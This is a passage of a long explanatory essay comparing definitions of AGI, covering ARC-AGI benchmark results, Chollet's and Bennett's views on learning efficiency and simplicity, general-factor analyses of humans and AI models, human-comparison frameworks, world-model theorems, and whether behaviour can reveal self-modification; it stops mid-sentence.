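ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The leading models now learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as humans do, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions. This result is hard to explain by memorization because the games are hidden. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. This is good evidence that the model can learn a new environment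 from little experience.

It is much weaker evidence about the ratio in Chollet's formula, because the tests don't measure P, the prior knowledge a player brings to a game. A frontier model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and perhaps from many practice puzzles and games. ARC Prize can hide the test games, but it can't subtract what a model learned beforehand. Humans also bring prior knowledge, from evolution and years of play, and nobody knows how the two amounts compare for a given game. If the model's P is much higher, equal skill after equal play would make the human more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

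Some lower-scoring systems may therefore illustrate the definition better than the leaders do. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden, and it solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 67 cents. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honored in 2025, trains on a single puzzle at a time with no earlier training and solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These systems score far below GPT-6 Astra but might not rank far below it under Chollet's formula.

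Low cost isn't enough to show intelligence either. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. AlexNot uses very little data and computing, but Case and Danger supplied it with pattern-matchers for basic concepts, which count toward P.

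The effect of the harness also raises the question of which system the score describes. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long records was enough to triple the score. The same model then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Chollet's definition applies to whole systems, so the score can legitimately include the memory. But part of the rise from under 1% in spring to 99.9% in September came from letting models remember what they had worked out, rather than from models working things out faster.

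ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and replaces each version as AI catches up. It doesn't treat a solved test as proof of AGI. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can produce genuinely new ideas. By continuing to look for tasks that humans still learn better than AI, ARC Prize will learn a lot about AI's remaining weaknesses, but it won't get closer to measuring P.

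### Is the simplest explanation the best one?

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both use program length to decide what a good learner should infer. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that this is a mistake because simplicity is a property of how a rule is written, while generalization depends on what the rule does. All software also interacts with the world through an interpreter, such as a computer or a body, and changing the interpreter can change which rule is simplest without changing anything in the world.

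Suppose a lock accepts the codes 10, 20 and 40, and rejects 7. The rules "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" both fit. Which rule is simpler depends on the notation. In decimal, multiples of ten are the numbers that end in 0, while even numbers can end in any of five digits. In binary, even numbers are the ones that end in 0, and the test for multiples of ten is more complicated. In any notation, however, "even numbers" allows everything that "multiples of ten" allows, and more.

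Bennett calls a rule weaker if it constrains behavior less, and recommends the weakest rule that still meets the system's requirements. Simple rules often generalize well, but Bennett attributes this to their weakness rather than their simplicity, because a system with a finite vocabulary that has to make accurate predictions will come to use its simplest expressions for its weakest and most widely useful constraints.

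Bennett reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest. Bennett's earlier paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), gives the result as 1.1 to 5 times the rate, which would be an improvement of 10% to 400%. The weakest rule generalized better on either reading, but if the earlier paper's wording is right, the improvement was as small as 10% at the low end. Binary arithmetic is also only a small part of what an intelligent system has to learn.

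Weakness has its own problem, because it favors "any number except 7" over "even numbers" when both fit the lock. Bennett compares only rules that a given language can express, so a language that can't express "except 7" avoids this problem. But then the choice of language matters, much as the choice of reference machine does for Kolmogorov complexity. The 2023 argument for weakness also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, so someone who thinks, like Legg and Hutter, that regular environments deserve more weight need not accept it.

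The ARC results suggest that simplicity is at least an adequate guide in some cases. CompressARC and AlexNot both look for short descriptions, and both solve puzzles they have never seen. Bennett's explanation would also predict this, since people designed the puzzles around concepts they find easy to express.

Bennett's own definition of intelligence is close to Wang's, but includes hardware and surroundings along with software. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some that the other can't. If each can do something the other can't, neither ranks higher. To count as AGI, a system must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan experiments, learn causes and effects, and decide when to stop exploring and use what is known.

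### Learning in use, at a bearable cost

Wang's and Xu's definitions of general intelligence require a system to keep learning after its designers have finished building it. An open environment will eventually present situations that the system's training didn't cover. The lookup table and a model with fixed weights and no memory both fail this requirement, however much knowledge they store.

A system with fixed weights can still qualify as intelligent if it learns in another way. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try short batches of actions to test their guesses about a game. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts they may reuse in files that remain available when the model's working context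 fills up. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the test. By Xu's standard, the system still shows intelligence during testing, because its internal state changes and its play improves.

Vakde's model instead learns by adjusting its weights on the puzzles it has to solve. Either method can satisfy the definitions, but neither example is an open system in Wang's sense. Both learn only during a test, in a format their designers knew, while Wang wants a system that keeps learning from any kind of experience for as long as it runs.

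A system that learns indefinitely with finite memory also has to forget. Xu argues that theories which assume unlimited resources overlook the need to choose what to discard once a system's data exceed its capacity. Condensing a long game record, as the provider adapters do, is a modest example. Wang's design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), handles limited resources more thoroughly. It divides its time and memory among many tasks at once, using priorities learned from experience, and it may work through the same task differently the second time because its beliefs have changed.

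None of this requires a system to rewrite its program. In NARS, the grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, apart from some adjustable parameters, while beliefs, goals and skills can be revised. It can therefore learn new ways of solving problems without changing the rules it uses to learn them. Frieder's agents come closer to rewriting their own program, since the scripts they write and reuse are programs. But an agent adds these scripts to a collection, and the model and the software that runs it stay the same.

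Limited resources give a system a reason to modify itself, although not under Chollet's formula, which doesn't count computation. For a system with Wang's deadlines, rewriting its code to halve the computation it needs could be very valuable, because it would then have time for tasks it would otherwise have to drop. Whether the system should do the rewriting itself depends on how many resources the search for better code would use, and on whether its designers could make the same improvement with fewer.

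## Definitions by comparison with human abilities

Humans are the only uncontested example of general intelligence, so many people define AGI as a system that can match them. This avoids having to weight every computable environment, but somebody still has to choose which abilities to compare, which people to compare against and what threshold to set. Most of these definitions are also based on what a system can do, regardless of how much data or computation it needed to acquire those abilities.

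### What g measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, g, for general intelligence, accounts for this. To estimate g, researchers give many people many tests and find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Different sets of tests give almost the same g, which also predicts school and job performance.

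But g is a statistic about a group. One person's scores can't show correlations between tests, and g would vanish if everyone in a population had identical scores, however clever they were. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical g from a psychological g, a mental capacity that causes the correlations, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or fast neural processing. The correlations alone don't show that such a capacity exists.

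Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, offered a different explanation in 1916. Suppose the mind has ten independent processes that vary equally between people, and each test score is the sum of the strengths of six of them. Any two tests share at least two processes, so their correlation is at least 2/6, or about 0.33. Every test then correlates with every other, even if no single process contributes to all of them. Abilities might also correlate because they help one another develop, as when reading builds knowledge that people later use in reasoning. So the designers of an AGI can't infer from the existence of g that there is one central mechanism to build.

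### A general factor across AI models

Krakauer looked for a similar factor, which he called G, by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the scores missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. All the correlations were positive, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

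Some of this reflects newer models being better at everything. Once Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together, and found that g accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer attributes this fall to laboratories moving away from a shared approach of larger models and more data. A second factor may have appeared alongside g after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived, but he had only four such models, too few to test this.

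The decline is plausible but uncertain, since each of the two periods has only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As scores approach the maximum, models can differ less in their overall scores, which could weaken G even if laboratories had not specialized.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker. After he subtracted G from the scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to G, each model's five remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative.

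G also measures something different from what most people mean by AGI. If every model scored between 95% and 100% on every test, with the small differences scattered at random, there would be no G, but all the models would be very general. A family of weak models that differed only in overall ability would have a strong G.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologists' tests more directly. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper selects ten broad abilities and gives each a maximum score of 10%, so a total of 100% means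 AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a new puzzle | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 2% | 4% |
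| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two careful graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

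GPT-5 is now an old model, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is little evidence about current AI. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares some later systems, but on a different set of eight dimensions. The two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with language and factual memory among the strongest areas and action planning among the weakest.

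The zeros for memory storage raise the question of what counts as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a system makes up for missing long-term memory by rereading a huge record of past events or searching a database. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks of accumulated experience. But a system that searched its saved conversations well enough could tell a user what they had discussed yesterday. It should get credit for that answer if the definition concerns performance, but if the definition concerns the underlying ability, graders need to know how the system produced the answer.

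### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses that would cripple a system in practice.

Suppose system A scores 60% in both reasoning and memory, while system B scores 100% in reasoning and 20% in memory. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60%. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, which is 60% for A but about 45% for B. If B's memory score fell to zero, its arithmetic mean would be 50%, but its geometric mean would be zero regardless of its reasoning score.

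Both are cases of a general formula for n scores:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean (about 33% for the original B) at p = −1. As p decreases further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (one point above its published total) to 24%.

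These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39% and raised the combined score from 24% to about 36%. Probably no one can measure long-term memory precisely enough to justify choosing one replacement value over the other.

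Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are not on the same scale.

The stricter means can penalize a single weakness too heavily. Someone deaf from birth might score close to zero on auditory processing, which would pull the geometric mean down sharply, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Whether a weakness severely limits a system depends on the ability and on whether the system can work around it. The choice of mean affects how far a system is judged to fall short of AGI, but it doesn't change the threshold, since each of these means reaches 100% only when all ten scores do.

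### Levels instead of a single threshold

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework treats autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level without acting on its own.

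The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they proposed five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

Two papers from Google DeepMind developed the framework further in 2026. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's level as the floor of its general capability, above which particular abilities may spike. This is close to Fourati's extreme case, in which only the lowest score counts. Morris, Altman and colleagues also add a jaggedness index, which measures how unevenly a system performs compared with humans. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the system is above or below the human average, with a cap such as 3 in either direction. The index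 is the standard deviation of these numbers.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and less uneven, but the example has only these two tasks, and its human average for mathematics comes from experts.

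Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, replace the single level with a profile of ten faculties. Their list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' but adds attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They would test a system on private tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and report what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. They don't yet have good tests for several faculties, including learning and attention.

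One of their example profiles is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people don't meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. They are probably positively correlated, as g implies, but even if each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would be. A machine that met this standard would therefore be more evenly capable than nearly everyone it was compared with.

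### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the Levels of AGI, this definition includes autonomy and requires a system to do better than humans rather than match them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as increasingly about the present rather than a future AGI.

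An economic definition suits people who mainly want to know how AI will affect jobs. But the value of work changes when machines can do it. Suppose AI outperforms humans at tasks worth $60 out of every $100 of work. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, while the rest keep their price. The automated tasks are now worth $6 and the others $40, so AI outperforms humans at only 13% of the work by value. Unless the definition fixed prices at an earlier date, the AI would no longer count as an AGI, because its success lowered the value of the tasks it does.

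OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Morris and colleagues expect that a system with uneven abilities could replace workers in some sectors well before its weakest abilities reached the higher levels of AGI.

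### One person or ten thousand experts

Genewein and colleagues use a median-human standard for AGI, which describes a system roughly as intelligent as one person. They equate it with "competent AGI", although that level compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. The two standards can differ greatly for skills that most adults lack, such as translating Portuguese. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects because current models already exceed humans at many things.

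Their standard for ASI is much higher, since an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 because human ability grows with human tools. Without a cut-off, the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever surpass them.

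A system as good as human experts across a broad range of tasks, but no better, would fall between the two definitions. Genewein and colleagues accept that some people would call it a superintelligence, but don't give it a name.

### Is "human-level" a definite property?

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

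Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" does not define AGI. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Humans also owe much of their success to having adapted to a narrow range of conditions, so matching them would not show that a system is general. Majumdar calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison and holds that a claim that a system is an AGI is meaningful only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance and a resource budget.

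He adds that even a very small change in the distribution can disqualify a system as an AGI. Suppose the threshold is success on 95% of tasks, weighted by frequency, and a system just reaches it. If 1% of the weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, its success rate falls to 94% and it no longer qualifies, although its performance has hardly changed. This can happen with any pass mark, and it is a reason to report the score along with the label.

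Genewein and colleagues think a rough threshold is enough for studying how AI might develop from AGI to ASI. Because they treat intelligence as a continuum, they need only a clear gap between the two. A rough threshold also works well for planning, since a government preparing for systems far beyond human experts doesn't need to know the exact day a system passed the median adult. But a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives would need something like Majumdar's list.

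Burnell and colleagues' procedure covers much of that list by specifying a human sample, a set of tasks and common testing conditions. This gives "human-level" a definite meaning, though the meaning would change with a different sample or set of tasks. Majumdar is right that humans are not fully general, but this does little to weaken these definitions, because a system only has to be as general as humans to meet them.

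### Passing with a collection of specialists

Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, and note that the human brain has modules too. A program that sent tasks to many specialized systems and combined their results could therefore pass. It would have to combine them because many tasks use several abilities at once. Following a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory. The framework doesn't require the specialized systems to share a single general mechanism, and the evidence for g doesn't show that humans have one.

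Most of these definitions do require learning. *Levels of AGI* calls for a general system to learn new skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues require it to retain new information. They suggest that a module could continually adjust a model's weights to store its experiences. This would change the program's data but could leave the program itself unchanged. A system could therefore meet any of these definitions without self-modification, and rewriting its own code would count in its favor only if its performance improved.

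Majumdar draws one conclusion about self-improvement, which is that a scheme in which a system certifies each new version of itself as an AGI is ill-posed. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI by his definition, and this applies to an agent's judgment of itself. Few practical schemes would need such a certificate, because a developer or a system can keep a new version if it runs faster or scores higher on particular tests.

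Reaching the human level also doesn't determine what happens next. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and they expect some strategically important kinds of AI to arrive before AGI and others after it. A system with excellent programming and research skills but no hearing would score below 100% on their scale, yet it might still speed up AI research a great deal. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest watching for unusually strong performance in the skills used in AI research, because a test for a minimum level of general ability could miss it. Conversely, a system could match the median adult on every ability and contribute little to AI research, since the median adult can't do it.

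## What performance-based definitions require inside an agent

In 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin left open whether what an intelligent system does implies how it works. Researchers have since partly answered this by proving that an agent that reliably achieves enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. But no score based on behavior alone can require an agent to modify itself, because a fixed program can behave exactly like a self-modifying one.

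### Why a general agent must contain a world model

A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their results, while a model-free agent learns which actions work without predicting their results. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can emerge in agents that simply act and react. If he was right, AGI developers could avoid the difficult job of modeling the real world.

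People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model more narrowly, as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves to a particular state when the agent takes a particular action in its current state. Someone who knows these probabilities for every state and action can simulate the environment.

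Their theorem relies on three sets of assumptions:

- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- **The goals** are sequences of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
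- **The agent** receives a goal as an input and doesn't choose its actions at random. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Anyone who can query such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

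|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

It doesn't matter how the agent works or how its developers trained it.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door 70% of the time, and the door always swings shut again. The robot's goal is either to start by raising its left arm and have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or to start by raising its right arm and have the door open on more than k of them.

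The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6, and its left arm from 7 onward. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, giving an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The robot doesn't have to push the door, because its first action for each value of k provides all the information.

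An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.55 and 0.75.

Each push adds two subgoals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the choice of arm adds one more for the whole goal. A goal with m pushes therefore has a depth of 2m + 1, and the limit on the error becomes √(P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ))). For a perfect agent and this door, the limit is about 0.145 with 10 pushes and 0.0145 with 1,000. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its guarantee holds for long enough goals.

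The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. Suppose one push in 10,000 breaks the door. With goals of 1,000 pushes, the limit on the error is about 0.0003, or three times the probability of a break, so an agent could meet the standard without having learned that the door can break.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. To open a door, such an agent has to know that pushing works better than knocking, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about these probabilities can be learned from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals. A definition of intelligence therefore implies a world model only if the definition includes goals that take more than one step.

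### Average scores, hidden states and new environments

The theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal, while universal intelligence and pragmatic general intelligence are averages. An agent can have a high average and still fail completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was about 0.16 for the agents with the least training and 0.03 for those with the most.

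This is some evidence that doing well on average is enough. However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a model from its exploration and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that a model-free agent with a high average score would contain one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so a guarantee of only one half wouldn't show that the agent knew anything about the door.

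Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either on several openings in a row or on a single failure. A perfect agent prefers to bet on three openings in a row (34% likely) over a failure (30%), but prefers a failure over four openings in a row (24%). These two choices alone show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

The extended theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in, but two features of the setup weaken this result. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. There is also no deadline, so after its first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if the goals referred only to its observations, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Goyal and Yadav,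 in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result for agents with incomplete information. They assume the environment regularly resets, so the agent can be tested repeatedly, and show that an optimal agent must encode a model that predicts its observations.

All these results concern many goals in one environment, while Legg and Hutter's definition calls for success in many environments. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose a lamp and a heater in a room always come on together. A robot that pursues goals in that room only has to know that they do. If somebody unplugs the lamp, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp was triggering the heater or the heater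 was triggering the lamp.

### What the theorem implies for designers

An agent new to an environment can't meet the theorem's conditions, because it can't yet know which bet is better. The theorem therefore concerns what an agent must have learned by the time it is reliable, and the agent's designers don't have to build the model in. Richens and colleagues infer that nobody can train a general agent for a domain that is too hard to model, and that agents will need to do some learning while they operate.

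They also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since developers can't avoid the problem of learning a world model. The finished agent must have a world model, but model-free training might still be the easiest way to produce that agent. If an agent must acquire a model to succeed, rewarding success may be enough to make it acquire one.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions, and one could extract the probabilities from it, although the table doesn't predict or plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" is more accurate than "need" because the proof concerns information the policy encodes.

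### Prediction and planning in current models

AIXI has a predictor and a planner, and Genewein and colleagues argue that current AI development can be seen as approximating both.

Language models learn to predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. If a model gives a probability of p to the piece of text that comes next, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a penalty of three. The total penalty is almost exactly the size of the file the model could compress the text into, so better prediction and better compression are the same thing. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, is the theoretical limit because it has the lowest total prediction error averaged over all computable environments.

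A model that trains on sequences from many sources also learns to infer which source produced a given sequence. Suppose half of its training sequences come from fair coins and half from two-headed coins. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads is 8/9, and the probability of another head is about 94%. A network can reach the lowest possible penalty only by predicting heads with that probability. It then predicts as AIXI would with these two hypotheses, even though its weights stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers could in principle extend this kind of training to AIXI's mixture of every computable hypothesis.

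Planning may come from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it search through options and act on them. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to plan without a separate planner. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how closely either approach matches AIXI's planning. Other research they cite suggests that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does.

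These arguments give a reason to think that an agent could do a lot with prediction and planning, but they don't show that every general agent must have both. The world-model theorem supports the case for prediction much more than the case for planning. Genewein and colleagues also assume that the networks are expressive enough and the training methods powerful enough. They acknowledge that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

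### A fixed program can behave like a self-modifying one

A world model is information, and an agent's choices can reveal whether it has that information. But an agent that rewrites its program can make exactly the same choices as one that doesn't, so choices alone don't show whether an agent rewrites its program.

The self-modifying player of the Two Coins Game replaces its tallying routine with one that looks for patterns. A programmer could store this player's whole program as data in the memory of another program, called an interpreter, which reads the stored instructions one at a time and carries them out. When an instruction calls for replacing the tallying routine, the interpreter changes the stored data and reads the new routine from then on, without ever changing its own instructions.

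The original player and the interpreted one make the same guess after every possible history, so they have the same universal intelligence. The same construction works for any self-modifying program, so no score that depends only on behavior can require self-modification. Szegedy objected in 2002 that rebuilding the lower layers of a universal machine doesn't extend what it can do in principle, and this argument makes part of that objection precise.

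The program in the interpreter's memory still modifies itself, although the interpreter does not. But some agents with very high scores don't modify themselves at any level. AIXI's methods for weighing hypotheses and for planning never change, and no agent has a higher universal intelligence. The lookup tables that come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score don't change either.

The argument assumes that the environment can't inspect or alter the agent's program. But an embedded agent's environment could reward it for having one program rather than another.

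### What changes when time counts

An interpreter takes several steps to carry out each instruction it reads. If it takes 20 steps per instruction, the interpreted player uses 20 times as much computation to make the same guesses. Its efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides success by resource use, falls to a twentieth of the original player's. It might also miss deadlines that the original player would meet, which would count against it by Wang's standard.

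But the factor of 20 stays the same for a task of any size, while the savings from a better algorithm can grow with the task. Suppose the player's first routine takes n² steps to analyze n tosses, and its replacement takes 10n. For 10,000 tosses, the first routine takes 100 million steps and the replacement takes 100,000. An interpreter running the replacement takes 2 million steps, which keeps most of the benefit.

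A system also has to find the better algorithm. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a fixed program, M, that does this for any problem with a precise definition. The definition can be a slow program that gives the right answers. M then runs three procedures in parallel:

- The first gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through every possible formal proof, looking for ones that establish that some program p always gives the right answer and never takes more than tₚ(x) steps on an input x.
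- The second also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the input that M has to deal with, and gives more time to shorter programs with shorter descriptions of their limits.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest time limit so far for one step, then starts again with two steps, then four, and so on. At each restart it switches to a faster program if M has found one.

Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof,

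time of M on x ≤ 5 · tₚ(x) + dₚ · (time needed to compute tₚ(x)) + cₚ.

The constants dₚ and cₚ depend on p but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the third procedure. Its repeated restarts can make it take up to four times as long as the program it is running, and it gets only four fifths of the computing time.

M's three procedures stay the same while its list of programs grows. The bound applies to any program with the required proof, including one that rewrites itself, so such a program can be at most 5 times as fast as M on inputs large enough for the other terms to be negligible.

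Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known alternative takes some constant times n^2.81. Hutter did not know whether any method takes only d · n² log n steps for some constant d. If such a method exists and has the required proof, M takes about 5d · n² log n steps on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovers it.

### Why Hutter's algorithm is impractical

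The matrices would have to be unimaginably large, because the constants are

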